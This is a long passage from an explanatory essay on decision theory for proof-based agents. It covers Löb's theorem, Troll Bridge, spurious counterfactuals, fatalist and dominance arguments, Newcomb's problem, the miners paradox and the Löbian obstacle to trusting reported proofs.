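1. The agent takes action 1 and does not get 0. By the world's code, PA is therefore consistent.
2. By the agent's code, it takes action 1 only if its search succeeds. So PA proves A = 1 → U = 10.
3. PA can also prove that this proof exists, and that an agent with this code will therefore take action 1. So PA proves A = 1.
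4. From the theorems in steps 2 and 3, PA proves U = 10. It therefore proves "A = 1 and U ≠ 0", which is T's extra axiom.
5. Since the extra axiom is already a theorem of PA, T has the same theorems as PA. PA is consistent by step 1, so T is consistent.

T has now proved its own consistency, so by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem T is inconsistent. This means that PA refutes the extra axiom. PA therefore proves that the agent does not both take action 1 and get something other than 0, which is the same as A = 1 → U = 0. (Step 3 relies on the fact that PA proves □P → □□P for every P, one of three conditions on provability that Löb formulated and that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* sets out.)

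The agent's search must then fail. If PA also proved A = 1 → U = 10, the two conditionals together would prove that the agent does not take action 1. But the agent would have found the second conditional and taken action 1. PA could verify this, so PA would be inconsistent.

This differs from the five-and-ten problem in *Embedded Agency*, where the bad conditional about the $10 bill follows from a proof that the agent doesn't take it. Here PA can't prove that the agent rejects action 1 (A ≠ 1), because it can't rule out its own inconsistency. If PA were inconsistent, it would prove every sentence, including the one the agent is looking for, and the agent would take action 1 and get 0. A chicken rule would therefore not be triggered.

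The example was meant to challenge a conjecture by Garrabrant about how to recognise real counterfactuals. Roughly, if PA proves that A implies B and does not prove that A implies not-B, then B would happen if A did. By this test, if the agent took action 1, it would get 0 and PA would be inconsistent. But it is hard to see how the consistency of arithmetic could depend on a program's output.

Limiting the agent to proofs of up to n characters doesn't help, because the length of the proof of A = 1 → U = 0 grows only in proportion to the logarithm of n. PA can then also prove A = 1 → U = 10, by tracing the agent's computation to show that it takes action 2, but that proof must be too long for the agent to find. So a rule that selects the conditional with the much shorter proof also gives the wrong answer.

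*A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture* traces the error to step 2, an inference from the action back to the search that caused it. The inference is logically valid but "causally backwards". Setting the action to 1 by an intervention in a causal graph would avoid the error, because it would reveal nothing about the search, but logic has no accepted equivalent of such an intervention.

A stronger formal system helps only in this particular world. An agent that searches for proofs in PA plus the axiom "PA is consistent" immediately proves that action 1 yields 10, and takes it. But if the payoff depended on the consistency of the stronger system, the new agent would fail for the same reason.

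### When the payoff depends on what is provable about the agent

Modal UDT, which searches for proofs from the best outcome down, has the same problem in a world whose definition doesn't refer to consistency. Action a₂ yields 5. Action a₁ yields 10, unless it is provable that the agent does not take a₁, in which case it yields 0. If the proof system is sound, any agent that takes a₁ gets 10, because a proof that it doesn't take a₁ would prove something false. But modal UDT takes a₂.

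Let A₁ mean that the agent takes a₁. PA proves A₁ → □¬A₁, which means that if the agent takes a₁, it is provable that the agent doesn't. The proof uses Löb's theorem.

1. Suppose that A₁ → □¬A₁ is provable. By the rules of the world, taking a₁ when □¬A₁ holds pays 0, so it is also provable that a₁ pays 0.
2. Suppose that the agent takes a₁. It can always prove that a₂ pays 5, so its search never goes below 5. It must therefore have found a proof that a₁ pays 10 or a proof that a₁ pays 5.
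3. Either result contradicts the provable result that a₁ pays 0. The two together show that the agent does not take a₁, so □¬A₁ holds.

This proves □(A₁ → □¬A₁) → (A₁ → □¬A₁), so A₁ → □¬A₁ is provable by Löb's theorem. The agent then proves that a₁ yields 0, so it takes a₂.

One way to understand this is to imagine the agent considering every situation that its axioms don't rule out. PA can't prove its own consistency, so these include situations in which PA is inconsistent, and the agent takes a₁ only in those. So when the agent asks what a₁ would lead to, it learns what would happen if PA were inconsistent.

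The agent gets no warning of this. It can prove exactly one payoff for each action, which would normally suggest that it understands its options. A designer who checked only that each action had one provable payoff would approve the agent.

### Troll Bridge

Demski's *Troll Bridge*, which credits its results to Sam Eisenstat, describes an agent that wants to cross a river. A troll under the bridge will blow it up if the agent crosses "for a dumb reason", which in the simplest version means that the agent's logic, Peano arithmetic (PA), is inconsistent. Crossing gives a utility of +10 if PA is consistent and −10 if it is not. Staying off the bridge gives 0.

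The agent looks for proofs about each action, starting with the highest utility. It crosses if it proves that crossing gives 10. Failing that, it stays if it proves that staying gives 10, crosses if it proves that crossing gives 0, and stays in all other cases. Let D be the sentence "if the agent crosses, U = −10". The following argument can be carried out in PA.

1. Suppose that D is provable.
2. Suppose also that the agent crosses.
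3. By its code, the agent crosses only if PA proves that crossing gives 10 or that crossing gives 0.
4. Either theorem conflicts with D, so PA proves that the agent does not cross.
5. PA then also proves "if the agent crosses, U = 10", because the "if" clause is provably false. The agent looks for this sentence first, so PA can prove that the agent finds it and crosses. PA has now proved both that the agent crosses and that it doesn't, so PA is inconsistent.
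6. The troll therefore blows up the bridge, and U = −10.
7. So, if D is provable, crossing leads to −10, which is what D states.

PA has proved □D → D, so by Löb's theorem it proves D. The agent also proves that staying gives 0, and it stays off the bridge.

Demski's own derivation makes the two suppositions in the opposite order, so it uses Löb's theorem while still assuming that the agent crosses. A commenter pointed out that this is not valid in general. The theorem requires a proof of □D → D in the system itself, without extra assumptions. The derivation above avoids the problem by first supposing that D is provable.

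Contrary to a common objection, the derivation doesn't require the agent to prove its own consistency, which Gödel's theorem forbids. No step assumes that PA is consistent, and step 5 derives from the two suppositions that it is inconsistent. Proving □P → P for every sentence P would make the agent's system inconsistent, but the agent only needs to prove it for D, because Löb's theorem applies to single sentences. It does this by reading its own code and the troll's. Consistency matters only for predicting the agent from outside. If PA were inconsistent, the agent would find a proof that crossing gives 10, cross, and be blown up.

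Other readers object that once the derivation reaches an inconsistency, anything follows, so the same steps could prove that crossing makes 1 equal 2. This objection confuses □⊥ (PA proves a contradiction) with ⊥ (a contradiction). PA can't derive ⊥ from □⊥ unless PA is inconsistent, but it can derive "the bridge blows up" from □⊥, because the troll is programmed to blow up the bridge in that case.

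### An agent that weighs risks

An agent that acts only on proofs has no way to accept a small risk, so it is no surprise that it won't cross. Demski argues that an agent that uses probabilities won't cross either, even if it thinks its logic is probably consistent.

This agent gives probability 0 to anything its logic refutes. Its chicken rule makes it cross if P(cross) = 0 and stay if P(stay) = 0. Otherwise it takes the action with the higher expected utility, and stays if there is a tie. The troll blows up the bridge if the agent crosses because of the chicken rule. Suppose again that D is provable and that the agent crosses. Because D is provable, the expected utility of crossing is −10, which is less than 0, so the agent can't have crossed because of expected utility. It must have crossed because of the chicken rule, so the troll blows up the bridge. This proves □D → D, and therefore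 D. The agent becomes certain that crossing gives −10, and stays.

The size of the loss hardly matters. If the loss from the explosion were only 0.000001, an agent that put the chance of a safe crossing at 99% should value crossing at about 9.9. It would still stay off the bridge, because the proof leaves no probability on a safe crossing. *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020) reaches the same conclusion about a troll that blows up the bridge unless the agent believes that crossing has positive expected value. The agent refuses to cross whatever its prior beliefs.

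This feature separates Troll Bridge from a more ordinary learning problem. Suppose an agent learns purely by trial and error, and the troll punishes it whenever it crosses as an experiment. Whether this agent fails depends on its initial beliefs. If it starts out pessimistic, it may never learn to cross, but if it starts out optimistic, it will cross and keep crossing.

Adding random experiments to an agent that reasons logically doesn't help either if the troll also punishes experimental crossings. Once D is provable, the agent can cross only as an experiment or because of the chicken rule, and the troll punishes both. Demski also considers an agent based on logical induction, a method of assigning probabilities to mathematical sentences that improves as the agent finds more proofs. That agent might cross safely many times, for +10 each time, then stop when it finds the proof of D. Demski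 omits the derivation for this case, so this result is less well supported than the others.

A commenter questioned whether the argument applies to agents with limited time. If □ means "provable in PA", such an agent may not have found the proof of D and so may cross for good reasons. If □ means "provable within the agent's search limit", the ordinary form of Löb's theorem doesn't apply. Demski replied that Critch's bounded form should apply instead, though a limited search is not guaranteed to find the right proof. Critch assumed that a system can verify a proof of length ℓ with a second proof whose length is proportional to ℓ. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) shows that the bounded theorem needs only a weaker condition, that the second proof's length is at most polynomial in ℓ. It applies the theorem to a program much like FairBot, so its result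 is only indirectly relevant to Troll Bridge.

### Is the agent right to stay off the bridge?

Several readers of *Troll Bridge* thought the agent reasoned well. One said its argument was roughly that if it crosses, it must have proved that crossing is a good idea, so it has proved that it is consistent, so it is inconsistent and the bridge will blow up. Demski accepts that we should not expect an agent limited to provable results to cross, but objects that the agent is certain of an explosion when it should be unsure what would happen.

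Demski compares this to a chess player who sees a way to force checkmate in four moves by putting the queen in danger. The player rejects the move, reasoning that only poor players endanger their queens and that a poor player would bungle the checkmate. In the exchange that followed, Demski conceded that a move that looks foolish can be good evidence that the player is playing badly that day. But the reasoning becomes circular if the move looks foolish only because the player expects to bungle the moves that follow.

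The proof-based agent arguably has an independent reason to think crossing is foolish, since it knows it can't prove that crossing is safe. The probabilistic agent has no such reason, because it was free to cross as a calculated risk. The probabilistic agent's refusal is therefore much harder to defend, and the proof of D seems to be a poor guide to what that agent should do.

Another commenter distinguished between the agent and someone watching it. An observer who knows the agent's code and sees it step onto the bridge should infer that its logic has failed and expect an explosion. The agent is still deciding whether to step onto the bridge and has not seen itself do so, so the conditional that is right for the observer would be wrong for the agent.

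Demski thinks the dispute depends on whether an agent can reasonably treat its choice as controlling whether PA is consistent. Some defenders of proof-based decision theory think it can. If PA proves from the agent's source code that it won't cross, and it crosses, then PA is inconsistent, and an agent that can reason only in PA has no independent grounds for ruling out that inconsistency. This explains why the agent can't be certain that it would survive, but not why a probabilistic agent should discard its estimate of the odds because of a proof that works only if the agent accepts it.

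If the tank's controller proves from facts about the valve and the pipes that opening the valve will flood the factory, it should keep the valve shut. But a proof that depends on the premise that the controller would open the valve only if its reasoning had broken down doesn't show that opening the valve is dangerous. Demski doesn't expect such cases to be common and uses Troll Bridge mainly to test theories of counterfactuals.

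### Loosening the tie between belief and logic

The derivation requires the agent to become certain of whatever it proves. An agent that kept a little doubt about its theorems could still think crossing might be safe, and the step from □D to an explosion would fail. Demski (2021), in *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*, accepts that keeping some doubt can work but finds it unprincipled. By ordinary standards, an agent's beliefs improve as they follow its proofs more closely, but here that would make its decisions much worse. A designer would need a reason to stop at the right point besides the bad result in Troll Bridge.

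A reader of *Troll Bridge* proposed that the agent should instead stop, or return to its earlier beliefs, when a line of thought looks harmful. Demski objected that the proof of D is short, so the agent would have to stop very early, before its beliefs had become reliable. An agent that returns to its earlier beliefs must also avoid finding the same proof again, and it may work out what it was trying to forget from the fact that it went back.

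### Separating counterfactuals from conditionals

Both versions of the agent judge an action by adding "I take this action" to what they know and working out what follows. Evidential decision theory (EDT) also treats actions as evidence in this way. In a standard objection to EDT, a lesion causes both cancer and a tendency to smoke, while smoking itself is harmless. An agent following EDT still avoids smoking, because smoking would be evidence that it has the lesion. Demski calls Troll Bridge "the real smoking lesion", with inconsistent logic in place of the disease.

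The alternative is to give the agent counterfactuals that it doesn't compute from conditionals. These have to cover some impossible cases, because if a program's code determines that it won't cross, its crossing is logically impossible. Soares and Fallenstein argue in *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings* that agents embedded in their environments need a theory of such "counterpossibles" to make good decisions.

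Demski starts from a minimal rule for counterfactuals, which is that if the agent takes an action, whatever its counterfactual predicted for that action must happen. Suppose the agent expects +10 from crossing and 0 from staying, and chooses by these expectations. Even supposing that D is provable, it can still expect +10 and cross for that reason. Crossing then doesn't indicate that its logic has failed, so the troll leaves the bridge alone. The proof of □D → D therefore fails, and D is not a theorem. So the agent never actually has to believe one thing about crossing while having proved another.

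A commenter replied that such an agent is prepared to act on an expectation that it has proved false. Demski accepts this, but argues that the agent would have to do so only in a hypothetical case, since no such proof exists. The agent can also test its expectation by crossing, and each safe crossing supports it. A troll that punished any mismatch between the agent's counterfactuals and its conditionals would not defeat the agent either. That troll would punish everyone who doesn't follow EDT, and since EDT doesn't cross, nobody could cross safely and refusing to cross would not be a mistake.

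The minimal rule is too permissive to be the whole theory. Demski argues that if an agent's counterfactual expectations differ from its conditional ones in real choices, someone can offer it a Dutch book, a set of bets that it will accept even though together they guarantee a loss. So the two kinds of expectation should come to agree as the agent learns, but a proof of a conditional should not force the counterfactual expectation to change. Adding further axioms for counterfactuals might achieve this. So might basing counterfactuals on bets that the market refunds if the agent doesn't take the action, and whose prices don't automatically follow proofs like D. Demski had not worked out either approach in detail.

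## Guarantees that hold whatever the agent does

The proofs discussed so far mostly concern one action at a time. The tank's controller might instead have a proof that the pressure will stay below the limit for the next hour whether or not it opens the valve. This is an *either-way guarantee*, an assurance that an outcome will occur whichever action the agent takes. It seems to give the controller no reason to prefer either action.

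The controller might also have a proof that opening the valve gives a better result than keeping it shut, whether the pump is running fast or slow. Opening the valve then *dominates* keeping it shut, meaning that it does at least as well in every possible state of the world and better in some. In symbols, if U(a, s) is the utility of action a in state s, a dominates b when U(a, s) ≥ U(b, s) for every s, with > for at least one s. A proof of dominance seems to give a decisive reason to open the valve.

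People say "it holds either way" about both either-way guarantees and dominance. An either-way guarantee means the outcome is good whichever action the agent takes, whereas dominance means one particular action is better than the alternatives whatever the state of the world. Both kinds of reasoning go wrong when the agent overlooks a link between its action and something it treats as independent of that action.

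### The Idle Argument

An ancient argument concludes that acting is pointless because the outcome is guaranteed whatever you do. Cicero's *De Fato* (On Fate), written in 44 BC, applies it to a sick person. If you are fated to recover, you will recover whether or not you call a doctor. If you are fated not to recover, you won't, whether or not you call one. One of these is your fate, so there is no point in calling a doctor. Greek philosophers named this the Idle Argument because anyone who followed it would never do anything.

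Cicero points out that the argument works just as well without fate, because it can start from the claim that "you will recover" has always been true, or has always been false. This version is closer to the position of an agent with a proof, because the proof establishes only that a sentence is true. *On the 'standard' argument for fatalism* (1995), by the philosopher David Buller, identifies the Idle Argument with an argument that philosophers still discuss.

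The Stoic philosopher Chrysippus believed that everything happens by fate, so he needed a reply. According to Cicero, he distinguished simple facts from complex ones. If it is a simple fact that Socrates will die on a certain day, he will die then whatever he does. But if Laius is fated to have a son, Oedipus, nobody can add "whether or not Laius sleeps with a woman", because his fate includes both. Similarly, a prophecy that Milo will wrestle at Olympia doesn't mean that he will wrestle whether or not he has an opponent. And if the patient will recover because a doctor comes, calling the doctor is as much fated as the recovery.

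The reply shows that "you will recover" does not imply "you would recover without a doctor". It doesn't provide a way to tell which facts are simple, and for that the patient needs to know something about the illness. Carneades, a critic of the Stoics, also thought the Idle Argument was badly constructed, and he gave a different argument against fate. If everything happens by fate, he argued, all events follow necessarily from earlier causes and nothing is in our power, yet something is in our power. His argument is about whether people have choices at all, whereas the Idle Argument starts from the premise that the patient has a choice and concludes that it makes no difference.

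The Stoics may not have fully answered the Idle Argument. *Alexander of Aphrodisias' Lazy Arguments against Stoic Determinism* (2022) agrees with earlier scholars that many of Alexander's objections to the Stoics miss their target, but makes an exception for his version of this argument.

### The air-raid shelter

Dummett (1964), in *Bringing About the Past*, recalls a version of the argument that was popular in London during the bombing of the Second World War. When the siren sounds and someone sets off for the shelter, a fatalist objects that either you are going to be killed in this raid or you are not. If you are, any precautions you take will be ineffective, and if you are not, they will be unnecessary, so there is no point in taking any.

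The philosopher Dummett allows the fatalist to infer "if you don't take shelter, you won't be killed" from "you won't be killed". On some readings of "if", including the material conditional, the inference is valid. But on any such reading, "if you don't take shelter, you will be killed" can also be true. Both sentences are true if you do take shelter. So the fatalist's sentence is no evidence that taking shelter makes no difference.

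The two sentences do conflict on a counterfactual reading, so if the fatalist's sentence were true, the shelter would be superfluous. But on that reading, the fatalist's sentence doesn't follow from the fact that you will survive, since you may survive only because you will be in the shelter. The argument depends on using the material reading for one step and the counterfactual reading for the next.

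This rebuttal doesn't show that shelters work. On the material reading, a person who crosses their fingers and survives also makes it true that "if I don't cross my fingers, I will be killed". We need evidence about bombs and concrete to know that a shelter helps and crossed fingers don't.

In a 1975 discussion quoted in Charlow's *Modus Ponens and the Logic of Dominance Reasoning*, the philosopher Robert Stalnaker found a different fault in the argument. Whether I suppose that I will be killed or that I won't, it is reasonable to infer that precautions are pointless, but this doesn't follow logically from either supposition. A conclusion that follows logically in each of two cases also follows when I know only that one of them holds, but the same isn't true of a conclusion that is merely reasonable in each case. Charlow adds that many people reject both halves of the argument outright, because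 a sensible precaution reduces the risk even if it turns out to fail.

### Was the agent's action among the premises?

Chrysippus's reply and Dummett's both suggest testing an either-way guarantee by checking whether its premises include the agent's own action. Suppose the controller's program opens the valve whenever the pressure reaches 90% of the limit. From its program and some facts about the tank, the controller proves that the pressure will stay below the limit. It can then prove, by logic alone, "if I keep the valve shut, the pressure stays below the limit". But if the pressure will in fact reach 90%, this conditional may be true only because the program will open the valve, in which case the proof is spurious.

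To pass the test, the controller needs one derivation that assumes it opens the valve and another that assumes it keeps the valve shut. Neither derivation may use a premise about which action the controller will actually take. The commenter on Slepnev's post who wanted proofs to use no facts about the agent proposed essentially this test for single conditionals.

A premise can also depend on the agent's action without anyone noticing. Suppose 95 out of 100 people with an illness recover, and nearly all of them called a doctor. A new patient who plans to call one has good grounds for thinking she will probably recover, but the figure is little evidence that she will probably recover whether or not she calls. Similarly, if operators always opened the valve in time, a record of tanks that never burst is little evidence that a tank will hold when the valve stays shut.

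Dummett distinguishes two sources of knowledge about the future: prediction from causal laws and knowledge of one's own intentions. If my knowledge that an accident won't happen rests on my intention to prevent it, I can't use that knowledge as a reason to drop the intention, since I would then lose the knowledge too.

Dummett develops the point with a chief who dances to make the young men of the tribe brave on a lion hunt. The men travel for two days, hunt for two and spend two returning, and the chief dances for all six. An observer tells him that the last two days of dancing are pointless, since by then the men have either been brave or not. The chief can answer as the Londoner answered the fatalist, that perhaps the men were brave, but it may still be true that if he doesn't dance, they weren't.

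Dummett doesn't endorse the chief's beliefs about causes. He argues that there are three beliefs that nobody can keep together if put to a long enough test:

- The action makes the event more likely.
- The agent can perform the action or not, as it chooses.
- The agent can know whether the event occurs independently of whether it intends to perform the action.

We give up the third belief about many future events without noticing, but we normally keep it about past events and so conclude that dancing afterwards can't help. An agent with an either-way guarantee claims to have the knowledge described in the third belief about a future event, so if the guarantee is real, the agent's action can't affect whether the event occurs. In *Dummett on Bringing About the Past*, Garrett (2016) agrees that acting to affect the past is conceptually no more problematic than acting to affect the future, but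 denies that the agent's knowledge has to be limited for this to make sense.

An agent that doesn't make this check can put off a task indefinitely. For example, it might never press a button because it has proved that it will press the button later.

### What can still decide between the actions

Some either-way guarantees are real. Suppose the tank has a burst disc that the controller can't affect, a thin metal plate that breaks and releases the pressure before it reaches the limit. The pressure stays below the limit whether the valve is open or shut, and the proof relies only on the disc. The controller can then leave pressure out of the comparison and choose by what remains, such as the cost of replacing the disc, the water lost through the valve and the mess on the factory floor, none of which would count under a goal licence.

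The guarantee might also fail. Suppose opening the valve wastes $30 of water, and there is a 1% chance that the disc is defective. If it is defective and the valve is shut, the tank will rupture and cause $10,000 of damage. Keeping the valve shut then has an expected cost of 0.01 × $10,000 = $100, so opening it is better. Opening it remains better as long as the chance of a defect is above 0.3%, so a precaution can be worth taking even when the guarantee is very reliable.

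An argument about voting contains this mistake on a larger scale. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, a decision theory textbook, discusses the economist John Harsanyi's example of a measure that passes only if all 1,000 eligible voters vote for it. Harsanyi claimed that voters who care only about the common good would vote only if they were reasonably sure that everyone else would. Suppose each vote reduces social welfare by 1 unit, and passing the measure increases it by more than 1,000. If a voter thinks there is a 0.001 chance that all the others will vote for it, voting has an expected benefit of more than 0.001 × 1,000 = 1 unit, which outweighs the loss. So the voter has reason to vote even while being 99.9% sure that the measure will fail either way.

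Two actions can also share a worst case without being equally good. In another of the textbook's examples, 100 sheep have drunk contaminated water and will die without an antidote. One sheep in a thousand dies even with it. All the sheep could die whether or not the farmer treats them, so a farmer who looked only at the worst case would skip the antidote to save money. But the expected number of deaths is 0.1 with the antidote and 100 without it. Safety proofs often establish a limit on how bad things can get, and the same limit can apply to actions as different as these.

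### Dominance and the sure-thing principle

The statistician Leonard Savage, who helped found modern decision theory, called a rule closely related to dominance the *sure-thing principle*. Suppose an agent would prefer action a to action b if it knew that an event E would occur, and also if it knew that E would not occur. Then it should prefer a to b when it doesn't know whether E will occur. In Savage's example, a businessman is considering buying a property before a presidential election. He decides that he would buy it if he knew one party would win, and also if he knew the other would. He should therefore buy it without waiting for the result.

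The principle follows from the formula for expected utility, if the probability of E is the same for both actions. Writing p for that probability,

EU(a) = p · EU(a given E) + (1 − p) · EU(a given not E),

and the formula for b has the same weights. If a does better in both cases, its weighted average must be higher. But if the agent's choice changes p, the two formulas have different weights, and b can come out ahead by making the better case more likely. Dominance reasoning therefore requires that the states do not depend on the acts.

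*Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* illustrates the requirement with a student deciding whether to study for an exam. The student lists two states, "will pass" and "won't pass". In either state it is more fun not to study, so not studying dominates. This reasoning fails because studying affects which state occurs. The states need to describe how the result depends on studying, and three states are enough. In this table, passing is worth 10 and having fun is worth 2.

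| | Would pass either way | Would pass only by studying | Would fail either way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Don't study | 12 | 2 | 2 |

Neither action now dominates. Studying gains 8 in the middle column and loses 2 in the others, so it is the better choice if the middle column's probability is above 0.2. In the outer columns, the result is the same whatever the student does. The student made the Idle Argument's mistake in a different form by leaving the middle column out of the first table.

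In an example from the philosopher James Joyce, a driver parks in a rough neighbourhood, and a man offers to "protect" the car for $10. Drivers who refuse usually come back to a broken windscreen, which costs $400 to replace. If someone breaks the windscreen, the driver loses $410 after paying and $400 after refusing. If nobody does, the driver loses $10 after paying and nothing after refusing. Refusing is $10 better in both cases, but a driver who refused for that reason would probably end up with a $400 bill.

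Let p be the probability of a broken windscreen if the driver pays, and q the probability if the driver refuses. The expected cost is 10 + 400p for paying and 400q for refusing, so paying is better whenever q − p is more than 10/400, or 2.5 percentage points. If paying made no difference to the risk, p and q would be equal and the dominance argument would be correct.

Charlow uses a similar argument to question a basic rule of logic. Most smokers would rather smoke than not if they are going to get cancer, and would also rather smoke if they aren't. So it seems better to smoke. Charlow agrees that the decision problem is badly formed, since smoking causes cancer, but argues that this doesn't make either "if" sentence false. *Modus ponens*, the rule that derives B from A and "if A then B", then leads to the conclusion that people should smoke. Charlow prefers to keep the rule but exclude unreasonable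 ways of dividing up the possibilities. If that is right, a proof checker that checks only whether each step follows a standard rule could pass the argument for smoking. Someone would have to check separately how the possibilities were divided.

### Newcomb's problem

In the exam, windscreen and smoking cases, the action causes the state, and nearly everyone agrees that dominance reasoning fails. The answer is less clear when the action is only evidence about the state. Robert Nozick presented Newcomb's problem in 1969 as a case where dominance conflicts with another standard principle of choice, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* explains.

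By the time the agent chooses, the predictor has put $1,000,000 in the closed box or left it empty, and the open box holds $1,000. Taking both boxes therefore yields $1,000 more than taking only the closed box, whatever the closed box contains, but agents who take both almost always find it empty.

In evidential decision theory, the weights in the expected utility formula are the probabilities of the states given the action. Richard Jeffrey developed this approach, which, as Titelbaum, in *Decision Theory*, explains, improves on Savage's by covering states and acts that are probabilistically dependent. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, whichever choice the agent makes,

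EU(one box) = 0.99 × 1,000,000 = 990,000

EU(both boxes) = 0.01 × 1,000,000 + 1,000 = 11,000.

An evidential decision theorist therefore takes one box. The dominance argument fails on this view because the state is not probabilistically independent of the act. The predictor doesn't have to be very accurate, since taking one box has the higher expected payoff at any accuracy above 50.05%.

Causal decision theorists weight each outcome by the probability that the action would bring it about. The agent's choice can't change what is already in the box, so the probability that it contains the money, r, is the same for both actions. The expected utilities are 1,000,000r for taking one box and 1,000,000r + 1,000 for taking both. On this view, dominance reasoning requires only that the choice has no causal effect on what is in the box, and Newcomb's problem meets that condition.

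Dorst distinguishes how auspicious an act is from how effective it is in *Counterfactuals and Causal Decision Theory*. Taking one box is good news about the contents of the closed box, but it doesn't put money there. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the same distinction in a Prisoner's Dilemma between twins who reason alike but can't communicate. If one twin cooperates, the other probably will too, but neither twin's cooperation causes the other's.

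The evidential side can point out that agents who take one box usually leave with about a thousand times as much money, and that the agent knows this beforehand. The causal side can reply that the predictor rewards a certain kind of agent, and that an agent who faces an empty box never had a chance of getting the million. A friend who could see into the closed box would advise taking both, whatever was inside. Both arguments seem strong, and the underlying disagreement is about which kind of independence matters for choice.

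Whether one action dominates in Newcomb's problem depends on how the states are defined, and evidential and causal decision theorists can disagree about which states are acceptable. If the states are "the predictor is right" and "the predictor is wrong", neither action dominates. Taking one box gives $1,000,000 if the predictor is right and $0 if it is wrong, while taking both gives $1,000 if it is right and $1,001,000 if it is wrong. An evidential decision theorist can accept these states as independent of the act, because the predictor is equally accurate for both choices. A causal decision theorist can't, because once the prediction is fixed, the agent's choice determines whether it is right.

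The causal dominance principle may not be the best argument for taking both boxes. In *Why Take Both Boxes?*, Spencer and Wells use counterexamples to argue that the principle is false. They still defend taking both boxes, with an argument that relates rational choice to guidance and to getting the most actual value.

A more powerful proof system wouldn't resolve the dispute either. Nesov's agent takes one box because of what it proves from the world's code. The same code can also be used to prove that, for any fixed contents of the closed box, taking both gives $1,000 more. Both proofs are correct, so a designer has to decide which one the agent should act on.

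### The miners

Dominance can also seem to hold when a different action is best in each state. Kolodny and MacFarlane's *Ifs and Oughts* (2010) discusses a case from Derek Parfit, who credits Donald Regan. Ten miners are all in shaft A or all in shaft B, and rescuers don't know which. Floodwater is coming, and the rescuers have enough sandbags to block only one shaft. Blocking a shaft sends all the water into the other one. If the rescuers block neither, both shafts fill halfway and one miner drowns.

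| Miners saved | Miners in A | Miners in B |
|---|---|---|
| Block A | 10 | 0 |
| Block B | 0 | 10 |
| Block neither | 9 | 9 |

If the two locations are equally likely, blocking either shaft saves 5 miners on average and blocking neither saves 9, so the rescuers should block neither. Blocking A becomes the better choice only if they are more than 90% sure that the miners are there. But the rescuers might reason that they ought to block A if the miners are in A, and ought to block B if the miners are in B. Since the miners are in one of the two, it seems to follow that the rescuers ought to block one.

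Nothing the rescuers do moves the miners, so the states are independent of the acts. But "block a shaft" describes two actions, each of which is best in one state and disastrous in the other. Neither is dominant, because dominance requires the same action to do at least as well in every state.

Philosophers agree much more about what the rescuers should do than about where the argument fails. A common answer is that "ought" has an objective sense, which depends on all the facts, and a subjective sense, which depends on what the agent knows. On this view, the rescuers objectively ought to block whichever shaft the miners are in, and subjectively ought to block neither.

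Kolodny and MacFarlane object that this leaves advice unexplained. If an adviser who knows where the miners are says "no, you ought to block A", the adviser seems to disagree with the rescuers, not to use "ought" in another sense. They also imagine an adviser who doesn't know where the miners are but knows more about the water. This adviser can see that blocking A will certainly save nine, while blocking B or neither shaft would save either all ten or none. "You ought to block A" is then good advice. But blocking A isn't the best choice either given all the facts or given only what the rescuers know, so the adviser would need a third sense of "ought".

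They conclude that modus ponens isn't valid in general for sentences like these, although most everyday uses of it are fine. *A Partition-Based Semantics for Deontic Modals* (2026) also rejects the rule for such "oughts", using a theory of meaning that it prefers to an information-dependent one. Charlow reports a fairly broad consensus that the miners case doesn't require rejecting modus ponens. On that view, a good argument has to preserve what the reasoner knows. Rescuers who learn that the miners are in A may conclude that they ought to block A, but if they know only that the miners are in A or B, they can't combine the two cases.

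An agent that compares expected utilities can avoid the paradox without giving up modus ponens. It calculates expected utility from its own information, so blocking A scores 5 and blocking neither scores 9 wherever the miners are. The sentence "if the miners are in A, blocking A has the highest expected utility" is therefore false when they are in A and the agent doesn't know it. Kolodny and MacFarlane see rejecting such conditionals as a drawback, because people find them natural and because rejecting them makes advice hard to explain. That is a serious objection to a theory of what "ought" means in English, but a weaker one to a rule for choosing actions.

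They also consider a reply from the philosopher G. E. Moore, that people may act on what is probably best given all the facts. This doesn't help the rescuers, who know for certain that blocking neither shaft is not the best action given all the facts. It isn't a good rule in other cases either. A driver approaching a blind intersection on a country road may know that the road is probably clear, and that speeding through is best if it is. The driver should still slow down. If the danger were a mud puddle instead of another car, speeding through might be fine, even with the same probabilities and the same ranking of outcomes. A proof that only ranks the actions in each state can therefore leave the choice open, because it doesn't show how much better or worse they are.

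A more recent dispute concerns whether the rescuers can at least know that they objectively ought to block *a* shaft. *monotonicity and inadvisable oughts* (2020) discusses an argument that they can. The argument relies on the principle that if you ought to do something specific, such as block A, you also ought to do anything less specific that this involves, such as block a shaft. The essay rejects the principle because if the rescuers blocked a shaft, they might block the wrong one, and it can't be true that they ought to do something that would kill everyone.

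A formal proof can have the same gap. Suppose the tank has two relief valves, one of which is blocked. The controller may be able to prove that opening the working valve is better than its fallback of leaving both shut, without being able to prove which valve works. If opening the blocked valve would damage the tank, the proof doesn't justify opening one of them on a guess.

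## From "it is provable" to "it is true"

An agent that holds a proof can check each line and accept the conclusion, but often it knows only that a proof exists. Suppose another program reports to the tank's controller that it has proved the valve safe, but doesn't attach the proof. Both programs use the same formal system, and the controller knows that the other program makes no mistakes. Inside that system, the report is still weaker than the proof, though most people would consider them equally good. The report establishes □P, and to get from there to P the controller needs □P → P. By Löb's theorem, its system proves □P → P only if it already proves P.

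Weaver describes four situations in which an agent seems to know enough to act but its own rule still forbids the action. He adapted most of them from Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (2013), a paper on machines that build other machines.

### Four ways to know without being allowed to act

Weaver illustrated the case of the reporting assistant in an interview with MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which worked on the mathematics of safe AI. Someone wants to build a spaceship and must first be sure that it won't blow up. The proof is tedious, so the builder writes a program to fill in the details and proves that the program works correctly. The program reports success. The builder now knows that there is a proof that the ship is safe but, reasoning within one fixed system, still can't conclude that it is safe. The builder has to check the whole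 proof line by line, even though the result is certain beforehand.

In the second case, the agent proves without an assistant that a proof of A exists. It may even have an algorithm that provably writes out the proof, but the proof is astronomically long. The builder of the spaceship only wasted time on a needless check, whereas this agent can never finish one.

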